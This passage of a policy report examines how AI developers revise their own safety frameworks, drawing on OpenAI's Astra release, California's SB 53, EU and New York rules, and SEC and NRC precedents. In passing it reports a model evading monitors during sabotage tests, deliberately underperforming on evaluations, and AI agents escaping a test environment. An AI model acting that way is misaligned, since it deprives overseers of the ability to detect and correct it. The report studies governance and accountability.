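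However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, concedes that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage, and that it can deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. Under a strict standard written in advance, these findings might have counted as a failure, since monitoring was one of the main safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI responds that it relies mainly on the model's alignment, with monitoring as an additional layer, and that Astra violated security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

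Outsiders had little time to examine any of this before the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI declined to give a release date. It released the model two days later, though it initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI has been slower to publish the new framework it promised in August. In late September, it proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a further account of its practices that covers research, internal use and public release. It does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December,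 three months after the release that made one necessary.

### Writing a rule once it is needed

OpenAI's framework allowed it to end a halt by specifying safeguards, and OpenAI used that power before releasing Astra. It did not change the text, so in form this is closer to carrying out a rule than to amending one.

Whether filling such a gap loosens a framework depends on what the developer had to do while the gap was open. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development, so any standard that let development continue was a relaxation, even though the new safeguards were a large improvement on OpenAI's practice in July. If the framework had set no requirements for Critical models, any new standard would have made it stricter. The earlier versions of Anthropic's policy worked similarly to OpenAI's framework, since Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before training a model that needed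 it.

Some gaps in a framework require the developer to halt until it fills them. Filling such a gap deserves the same scrutiny as an amendment, even though it doesn't count as one, because the developer is setting its own conditions for doing something it could not do before.

There is a good argument for writing such a rule late. In April 2025, OpenAI had never had a Critical model and could only guess at what one would require. The Hugging Face breach then exposed weaknesses that a 2025 standard might well have missed. For example, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and wasn't watching the model that escaped. Hale and Borys would expect rules based on that experience to be better than rules based on guesses.

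The drawback of writing the standard late is that the developer may already know how its model performs, and could then set a requirement the model is certain to meet. Astra's refusal rate on the cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5 per cent. If OpenAI had written in 2025 that a Critical model must refuse 95 per cent, Astra would have fallen short, and the company would have had to improve it, delay it or lower the figure in public. If OpenAI had instead chosen a figure in late August, it could have picked 90 per cent, and nobody outside would have known that it had considered a stricter one. There is no particular reason to think that 95 per cent would be the right figure, and refusals are only one layer of protection.

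A developer can avoid this and keep most of the benefit of waiting by publishing the standard after it learns what the danger looks like but before it learns how the model scores. OpenAI had a chance to do so in August. It had learned a good deal from the breach by then, its final assessment of Astra was still weeks away, and its framework already called for starting work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. On 7 or 18 August, it could have published the results it would require and then tested Astra against them. Some early results were already in, so the separation would have been imperfect, but outsiders could have compared the final results with a requirement OpenAI had set beforehand.

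### The cases compared

The table applies the six tests to the three cases and to Anthropic's version 3.0.

| Revision | Direction | Timing | New evidence about the rule | Disclosure | Approval | Would the act have broken the earlier text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer test interval | Looser | After the late tests | Yes, but for a smaller change | Full, including the breach | Board approves, Trust advises | Yes |
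| Anthropic, May 2025: insiders excluded | Looser | 8 days before a release | None apparent | Log entry and redline | Board approves, Trust advises | Unknown |
| OpenAI, August to September 2026: safeguards for a Critical model | Looser than a halt, stricter than earlier practice | Complete 2 days before a release | Yes, from the Hugging Face breach | Practices and results, but no required results | Chief executive decides, Board may reverse | Depends on what "specified" means |
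| Anthropic, February 2026: version 3.0 | Mostly looser | Before any model tested the old rule | Some, mainly that higher safeguards might be unachievable | Long explanation that missed many details | Board approves, Trust advises | No such act when adopted |

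## What current law requires when a framework changes

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer that violates its own framework. The developer may still amend the framework first, and the state requires little more than a published explanation of the change. The European Union's code of practice and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 set somewhat different conditions for revisions, but neither forbids them.

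### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies its framework rules to "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

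The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal use of its models, and revision of the framework itself. The developer therefore has to write down its own rule of change, in Hart's sense. Because the developer must comply with its framework, it presumably breaks the law if it ignores that rule. California could also argue that an amendment that breaks the rule has no effect.

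The state requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to get the state's permission, warn anyone beforehand, list the individual changes or keep the old version online. Zhu found no drop in unannounced changes after the duty to publish took effect, so the duty has not obviously made revisions easier to follow.

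Soon after the bill passed, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that it doesn't define "material modification". Zhu applies the idea to individual commitments, whereas the statute refers to a modification of the framework as a whole. A developer might therefore argue that weakening one safeguard among dozens isn't material, though it would struggle to argue this if the safeguard was holding up a release.

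SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. It does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A company that fails to comply with its framework, publishes a misleading statement or omits a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a model that stays on sale for 90 days without a required safeguard is one violation or many. Stelling and colleagues also consider it legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework.

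A penalty of this size hardly changes the choice between amending and violating. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, openly violating a rule cost a developer $100 million and amending it cost $20 million. Under SB 53, violating would cost $101 million, and amending would cost almost the same as before, apart from the work of writing a justification. A court judgment might damage a company's reputation far more than the fine would, but that is also a reason to amend.

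The law probably has more effect on secret violations because it protects some of the people who could expose them. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a breach of the law to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. In the same calculation, a secret violation was cheaper than an amendment when the chance of discovery was one in ten. If protected reporting raised that chance to three in ten, the expected cost of the violation would be about $30 million, and amending in public would be cheaper for the developer.

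These employees can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. An engineer could therefore alert the Attorney General that a properly adopted amendment had made a release dangerous, although the state couldn't penalise the company under SB 53 merely for adopting the amendment.

### The EU Code of Practice and New York's RAISE Act

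The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning severe risk on a large scale. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. Zhu writes that they must also assess the framework at least every twelve months, attach to each update a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

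For example, the document that OpenAI wrote partly to meet the Code covers how the company identifies and measures risks, how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, what safeguards and security it uses, and who is responsible. It addresses four kinds of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.

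The European changelog duty covers every update, whereas California requires a justification only for material ones. But the AI Office may see more than the public does. OpenAI calls its published document a "publicly available summary" of its Safety & Security Framework under the Code. A company could change its full framework without changing such a summary, and outsiders comparing public versions would not detect the change.

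The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's rules on revision, including the 30-day deadline, the undefined term "material modification" and the good-faith exception for statements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

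New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California only requires it to describe the developer's approach. A page of generalities is therefore less likely to satisfy New York's law. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and could presumably define a material modification that way. It may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It is less clear whether the office could make developers wait before a looser rule takes effect, because the additional requirements the act mentions concern reporting and publication.

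### Enforcing a developer's own rules or setting a minimum

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own rules but hardly specifies how safe those rules must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* contrasts this with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer amended its framework.

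Suppose one developer promises safeguards that stop 90 per cent of misuse attempts, but they stop only 85 per cent. A second promises "appropriate" safeguards, and its safeguards stop 40 per cent. Under SB 53 the first developer has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although the second developer's model is much easier to misuse. If the law instead required every developer to stop 80 per cent, only the second would be in breach, and neither could change that by rewriting its framework.

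A law that enforces only what companies write gives them a reason to write less or more vaguely. But a legislature that set the threshold at 80 per cent would need evidence for it, and Anthropic's ambiguous biology results show how hard such evidence is to get. A legislature might also take years to correct a bad threshold in a statute, while a company can correct one in its framework within days.

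California sets minimum disclosure requirements that companies cannot remove by amending their frameworks. A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and ordinarily send the state a summary every three months of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours.

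SB 53 also limits one argument about marginal risk. It excludes dangers from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the broad category that includes large language models. A developer can't use this exclusion merely because a rival's model already gives the same dangerous instructions. But if the developer's framework contains a competitor clause, it can still lower its safeguards under that clause without violating the framework.

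The EU Code is somewhere in between. A framework has to meet the Code's criteria, so a company could properly adopt a revision, follow it faithfully and still fail to meet them. Dropping an important safeguard, for example, might conflict with OpenAI's promise to keep its document "state-of-the-art". But OpenAI wrote its own risk tiers and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the Code leaves a company considerable room to choose its level of safety.

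The companies have disagreed about how far such laws should go. Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. No federal law sets a minimum for safety frameworks, though members of Congress have proposed bills.

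### A timeline from day 0 to day 31

Suppose a developer's legally required framework forbids releasing a model past threshold T without safeguard S. On day 0, the developer's tests show that a new model has crossed T, and S isn't ready. On day 1, the developer follows its own amendment procedure and deletes the requirement for S. It releases the model on day 2 and publishes the new text, with a justification, on day 31.

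| Day | What the developer does | California | EU Code | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finds that the model has crossed T | No breach, unless the framework requires immediate action such as a halt | No breach, with the same exception | As in California |
| 1 | Deletes the requirement for S | Lawful if it follows its own procedure | Lawful if the new text still meets the Code's criteria | As in California |
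| 2 | Releases the model without S | Unsettled, because the public still has only the old text | Depends on whether the new framework meets the criteria | As in California |
| 8 | Nothing | Nothing due | Last day to give the AI Office the new text, barring holidays | Nothing due |
| 31 | Publishes the new text and a justification | On time | Too late, if the AI Office has not already received it | On time |

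In California, the main uncertainty is which version of its framework a company must follow after changing it but before publishing the change. The company can argue that the statute gives it 30 days to publish a framework it has already modified, so a modification can take effect before publication. The Attorney General could reply that the duties to comply with a framework and to publish it belong together, because nobody can hold a company to a secret text. If unpublished changes counted immediately, a company caught without a required safeguard could claim to have deleted the requirement 19 days earlier. The company's interpretation seems closer to the wording, but the company would need dated records to prove when it made the change.

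Even if the company is right, it may not be able to stay silent until day 31. The transparency report is due by the time of release, and it must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. If the company writes on day 2 that it did everything its framework requires, readers will check the old text and conclude that S is in place. The company knows this, so it would have trouble claiming that it made the statement in good faith. If it mentions the amendment, the public learns of it 29 days early. A brief report that lists the completed tests and leaves out S might avoid both outcomes, though the Attorney General could argue that it was incomplete.

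California's statute sets no standard for how good the justification on day 31 must be, so a company could apparently write that a competitor was about to release a similar model. A false justification is legally riskier than a weak one. If the company writes that S didn't work when its own tests showed that it did, it has probably made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

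The order of events also matters. If the company had released the model on day 2 and amended the framework on day 3, it would have broken the framework then in force, and the amendment would not undo that. If it had amended the framework on day 1 and published nothing by day 31, it would have broken the publication rule. But a company that amends its framework, then releases the model, and explains itself at the last permitted moment could face no penalty in California.

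In Europe, the AI Office should have the new framework by day 8, six days after the release. The Office can then ask whether the framework still meets the Code's criteria without S. It is unsettled how much a company may loosen its framework before it no longer meets them. The changelog may not help much because, in Zhu's view, it can satisfy the Code by describing a whole class of changes in one line, without identifying each commitment the company weakened.

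### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

If a developer reinterprets a rule without changing its text, the 30-day duty may never arise. An early dispute under SB 53 was about this kind of reinterpretation. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in the system card that this was the first release it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity. It was doing so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

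The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at the High level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as protections against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. If the framework required them and SB 53 covered that framework, OpenAI broke the law as well as its own rule.

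OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a clarification in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, which says the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

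Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. He objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the new one.

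Even if OpenAI reads the text correctly, it handled two uncertain measurements differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity without being able to establish that the model met that level, but concluded that the model fell short on autonomy, which it could not definitively measure. OpenAI may have had better evidence on autonomy, but if it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have applied the disputed safeguards.

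If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, SB 53's good-faith exception might protect its claim to have complied, because the exception covers statements. But the exception doesn't extend to the duty to comply, so if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincerity would not excuse the release, though it might reduce the penalty.

The clarification itself might also count as an amendment. If the framework originally required the safeguards for every model with High cyber ability, OpenAI narrowed the rule in the safety report and arguably owed the public a modified framework and a justification. OpenAI changed nothing if the rule always depended on autonomy. A regulator would have to settle what the old text meant before it could decide whether OpenAI had amended it.

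The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have brought a public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December. After the Hugging Face breach in July, Johnston argued that OpenAI could not give the same answer about the models involved because they plainly had long-range autonomy. Nolan noted that they had reportedly worked on their own for days.

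### Which document the law reaches

In February the argument was about the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI designated its new compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, as the one SB 53 requires. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law's requirements.

If OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra under the halt rule, this split might leave California unable to penalise it for continuing. The halt rule was in the Preparedness Framework. The compliance framework's top tier for cyberattack has nearly the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but the compliance framework does not include the promise to halt development. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk.

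SB 53 doesn't address a company with two frameworks, and the state could argue that both documents count. The law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices, and it refers readers to the older one for details on how it makes deployment decisions. OpenAI could answer that the law requires it to publish and follow a framework, and that it has clearly identified which document that is.

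The ban on misleading statements is easier to apply because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework, it could be liable even if it had no legal duty to follow the framework.

Anthropic similarly splits its rules between a compliance framework and a voluntary document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu reports that in the compliance framework, the company commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic could have dropped that commitment without giving California any justification, although it published a long one.

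Keeping a voluntary framework alongside the compliance framework can be useful. OpenAI intends its Preparedness Framework partly to advance the science of managing severe risks, and uses definitions there that don't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. A company that risked a fine for every ambitious promise would probably make fewer of them. But having two documents also lets the company choose which promises carry a penalty for breaking them. If it moves a commitment from the compliance framework to the voluntary one, it may have to justify the move. After that, it can weaken the commitment without triggering that statutory duty again, at least if the law applies only to the compliance framework.

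The procedure for amending a compliance framework may also be undemanding. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates and decides which are necessary. The company presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The framework doesn't require either body to approve a change or see it before it takes effect. OpenAI publishes a changelog with justifications within 30 days, the longest delay that California allows.

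The Midas Project's second accusation, in September 2026, concerned the new document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to the group, the compliance framework requires OpenAI to place each new model in a risk tier for each of the four kinds of risk. OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full version or Astra. Instead, it had published ratings under the Preparedness Framework, which, the group said, doesn't assess loss of control.

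OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and described the compliance framework as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

OpenAI's framework is less strict than the accusation suggests. In it, OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish details of its assessments, but it doesn't expressly promise a tier for each model and hasn't yet set any tiers for harmful manipulation. The group has a stronger argument under the statute's separate rule on transparency reports, which must summarise the risk assessments a developer makes under its framework. OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the risk of loss of control. If it did so for Astra, it had to publish a summary; otherwise, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI might reply that the alignment and monitoring results it published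 for Astra are that summary.

### Safety promises and deception law

General laws against deceiving the public can apply to either kind of framework, as they can to a blog post or an advertisement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have can break this rule whatever its framework requires.

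A promise that the company later withdraws is a harder case. If the company meant the promise at the time and said clearly that it might change, the promise was probably not deceptive. The argument for deception would be much stronger if salespeople were still advertising a rule that executives had already decided to drop. Internal records of when the company began planning a revision could therefore be important evidence.

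Privacy policies offer a partial precedent, since companies also write and amend those themselves. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold educational products. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then loosened its policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. The FTC treated that retroactive change as an unfair practice. The argument applies most easily to a customer who bought a long subscription because of a safety promise. It is less useful to people who never bought anything, although they bear much of the risk.

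By the autumn of 2026, the FTC was investigating OpenAI and other AI developers, reportedly including Anthropic. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports at the start of October that the probe was likely to escalate, and presents it as one of a growing number of official inquiries into AI companies' cybersecurity practices. Such an inquiry might well extend to the security promises in a company's framework, but nothing public shows that the FTC is investigating changes to frameworks.

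In late September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued in mid-November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public. According to the state, OpenAI gave assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment. A court has yet to decide these allegations. They concern a mismatch between OpenAI's statements and its conduct, which the state can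 try to prove without showing that OpenAI changed or broke a framework.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. Public nuisance law concerns harm or danger to the community, whether or not the company promised anything.

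The state is also asking for an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids particular conduct. SB 53 provides only a financial penalty when a developer fails to follow its framework. If a court ordered OpenAI to maintain a safeguard during testing, OpenAI would have to keep it unless it persuaded a court to change the order, even if it deleted the requirement from both of its frameworks.

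## Outside controls on changing self-written rules

A developer can delete a safeguard from its own framework, but it can't delete a court order. US regulators of stock markets, nuclear plants and consumer businesses have gentler ways to control how a company changes rules that it wrote itself. AI legislators could use six devices, most of which already exist in these fields:

- disclosure: the company must promptly report that it changed or waived a rule;
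- enumeration: it must list every change and say whether the rule became stricter or looser;
- delay: a looser rule takes effect only after a waiting period;
- approval: a looser rule takes effect only if a regulator agrees;
- no retroactive loosening: a looser rule doesn't apply to anything the company made or collected under the old one;
- an outside rule-holder: somebody other than the company writes and changes the rule.

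The earlier example can show how much each control would achieve. In that example, a developer deletes the requirement for safeguard S on day 1 and releases a model past threshold T on day 2, about three months before S is ready.

### Disclosing waivers as well as amendments

The code of conduct at Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, prohibited employees from profiting personally from a business that traded with Enron. The chief executive could waive this rule if he found that an arrangement would not harm the company. The board approved three waivers for the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, in 1999 and 2000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). The waivers let him set up investment funds that would do business mainly with Enron. The funds made hundreds of millions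 of dollars at Enron's expense.

The first waiver resembles an amendment made on the eve of a release. Enron's board approved it on 28 June 1999, two days before the end of the quarter. A former chairman of the audit committee explained that the company had not wanted to close its books without the protection that the first fund was supposed to provide against a fall in a volatile stock. The directors had received the proposal by fax three days before the meeting, which was held by telephone, lasted an hour and also covered a stock split, a corporate jet and a power plant.

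Most of the directors said that controls on the funds had reassured them about the conflict of interest. But the June proposal specified no controls, and the proposal for the second fund specified only one, that the chief accounting officer approve each deal. When an AI developer drops a rule and points to new oversight in its place, it is worth checking whether that oversight exists yet.

Two directors also told the Senate that the board had "applied" the code rather than waived it, although all three proposals had asked for a waiver. In this report's terms, they presented an exemption as an interpretation.

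US listed companies must now disclose to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, when they amend the code of ethics for their chief executive or senior finance officers, or grant one of them a waiver. Item 5.05 of the SEC's *Form 8-K* sets a deadline of four business days. For a waiver, the company must name the person and give the date. The rule also covers an "implicit waiver", which occurs when an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company takes no action within a reasonable time.

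The idea of an implicit waiver would be useful in AI. The state laws on frameworks require a developer to publish a material modification, but a developer that excuses one model from a rule, or tolerates a missing safeguard, hasn't modified its framework, so this requirement doesn't apply. A duty like the one in Item 5.05 would require the developer to report that it had released the model without the safeguard.

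Such a duty still depends on the company admitting that it departed from its rule. The Enron directors who thought they had applied the code would presumably have seen nothing to report, and OpenAI likewise said it had followed its framework in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report any disputed interpretation they relied on to release a model.

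Item 5.05 requires less than California does in one respect, because a company must briefly describe an amendment but need not justify it. Its record-keeping rules are better. A company that discloses a change on its website must leave the notice there for at least a year and keep the information for at least five more years. Standard public filings also make research easier. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures in SEC 8‐K*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, covers every disclosure filed under Item 5.05 from 2004 to 2020, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 50.

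Disclosure would not stop the developer in the example from releasing the model, because its report on the day-1 amendment would be due on day 5 at the earliest, three days after the release. The public would still learn of the change much sooner than under California's 30-day rule, which might make amending the framework less attractive.

Unreported waivers are easiest to see from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's four embedded assessors can also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators might well notice that S was missing and report it, but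 they have no power to hold the model back, and the companies agreed to their access voluntarily.

### Listing every change and its direction

A developer can disclose a revision and still leave readers to guess what it changed. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. The justification that California requires explains why a framework changed, but need not identify each change. The developer in the example could justify its new framework with several pages on the changing nature of AI risk and never mention S. Under Zhu's proposal, it would have to include an entry such as "Removed: models past T must have S before release. Effect: weaker."

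Listed companies already follow a similar rule when they amend their bylaws. If a company did not disclose the proposed amendment to shareholders in a proxy or information statement, Item 5.03 of the SEC's Form 8-K requires it to describe the provision it changed and the previous provision, if there was one. A developer that can write a thirty-page framework should be able to do the same for each commitment it changes, even in a revision as large as Anthropic's version 3.0.

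Auditors would benefit in particular. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as part of the new baseline. This will soon matter in the United States, where several AI companies have promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December.

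If an auditor arrived on day 3 of the example and compared the model with the framework then in force, the developer would pass. An auditor with a list of every change since the last audit would see that the developer had deleted the requirement for S the day before the release. The auditor could then ask why, and whether anyone had assessed the effect.

People who score frameworks face the same difficulty. Zhu recommends that they name the version they scored and rescore the framework after each revision. Anthropic's score in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, for example, dates from before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

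The Midas Project already runs a tracker that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu notes that the EU's AI Office already receives enough information to calculate the share of unannounced changes for every company that signed the Code of Practice.

The main weakness of enumeration is that the developer decides which changes are material and whether they strengthen or weaken the framework. It might call the removal of S a "simplification", or leave it off the list because other safeguards remain. A redline would show the deletion, but it might appear among hundreds of trivial edits. A revision that both strengthens and weakens the same commitment can also be hard to classify. Requiring both a list and a redline would at least let readers check one against the other.

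Even with a perfect list of changes, a developer could amend its framework one day and release a model the next. The change would be public, but people would have only one day to object.

### Making a looser rule wait

Executives who sell their own company's shares face much the same suspicion as a developer that amends its framework, because they often know things the public doesn't. In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which gave them a defence against insider trading charges. If an executive wrote a trading plan before learning inside information, trades made under that plan would be lawful even if the executive knew the information by the time of the trade.

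Executives soon found ways to exploit their power to start and cancel trading plans. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) describes some who began trading shortly after adopting a plan, in some cases the same day, and others who kept several overlapping plans and cancelled particular trades once they had inside information. In one analysis the SEC cites, sales within 30 days of a plan's adoption were about 50 per cent larger than sales six months or more afterwards. This is what one would expect if some early sellers used inside information, though it doesn't prove that they did.

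The SEC responded by imposing a waiting period, and the current text is in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*). A director or officer who wants the defence must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade. If the company has not yet reported its results for the quarter in which the plan was adopted, the wait continues until two business days after it does, but no longer than 120 days in total. Changing the amount, price or timing of a trade counts as ending the old plan and adopting a new one, so the wait begins again.

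A waiting period works best against a developer whose safeguard is only slightly late. Suppose a law let developers tighten their safety frameworks at once but made them wait 90 days for any loosening to take effect. If the developer in the example deletes the requirement for S on day 1, the deletion takes effect on day 91, when S is already finished. The developer gains nothing by amending and loses some reputation, so it would probably leave the rule alone. If S needed a year of work, however, the developer could amend at once and release the model about nine months before S was finished.

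Under such a rule, with a 90-day wait, the narrower security standard in Anthropic's May 2025 insider footnote would not have applied until 12 August. Anthropic would have had to show that it met the older standard when it released Claude Opus 4, or delay the release by up to 82 days. Either way, outsiders would have learned whether Anthropic needed the amendment.

The SEC also requires directors and officers to certify, when they adopt a plan, that they are not aware of any material nonpublic information about the company. A chief executive could similarly have to certify that the company has no unreleased model that would benefit from a looser rule. In the example, the chief executive could not truthfully sign on day 1 because the tests had found such a model the day before.

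Rule 10b5-1 doesn't forbid an executive to change a plan and trade the next day, but an executive who does so loses the defence. The nearest opportunity to use this structure in AI is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A liability law could offer some protection to a developer that followed its framework, but only if the relevant rule had been in force for 90 days. The developer in the example could still release on day 2, at its own legal risk.

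Delay has two main drawbacks. A harmful rule would stay in force for another three months, so urgent corrections would need an exception, which developers would try to use. A developer could also loosen its rules well in advance, just in case. But an early change is easier to contest, because critics would have time to object before any model depended on it, and the company would have a weaker excuse without a finished product and market pressure to point to.

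### Approval before loosening

The closest precedent for a control on self-written safety commitments comes from nuclear power. Each US plant operator writes a description of its quality assurance programme, which sets out how it checks that safety-related work is done properly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts the description. Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, the operator may then change the description on its own only if the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the NRC accepted. A change that reduces them needs the NRC's approval before the operator puts it into practice.

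The NRC introduced this control in 1983 because some operators had changed their programmes until they no longer conformed to its regulations. It has kept the approach for newer kinds of reactor. The eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, current to July 2026, repeats the rule almost word for word.

Before reducing a commitment, an operator must send the NRC every affected page, with a letter identifying the change, the reason for it, and the basis for concluding that the programme still meets federal criteria. If the NRC doesn't reply within 60 days, the operator may treat the change as accepted.

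The regulation also lists six kinds of change that don't count as reductions, and two of them bear on revisions that AI developers have made. An operator may replace a specific job title with a generic one if the new title clearly shows what the person does. Google DeepMind's replacement of three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" might well fail that test. An operator may also reorganise its staff if the people responsible for quality keep enough authority and independence from cost and schedule. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to show that it met this condition if it disbanded its preparedness team, which the *Financial Times* reported and OpenAI denies.

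In the example, deleting the requirement for S is clearly a reduction, so the developer would have to ask the regulator for approval. If the regulator refused, the release would have to wait for S. If new tests had shown that S was useless, the regulator could approve the change within days, with little delay to the release. This is the main advantage of approval over a fixed waiting period, which delays good and bad amendments equally.

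The advantage disappears if the regulator lacks the time or expertise to judge the proposed change. Under the NRC's 60-day limit, the release could go ahead on day 61 if the regulator hadn't answered, about a month before S was ready. Legislators could instead treat silence as a refusal, but then an understaffed office would leave bad rules in place.

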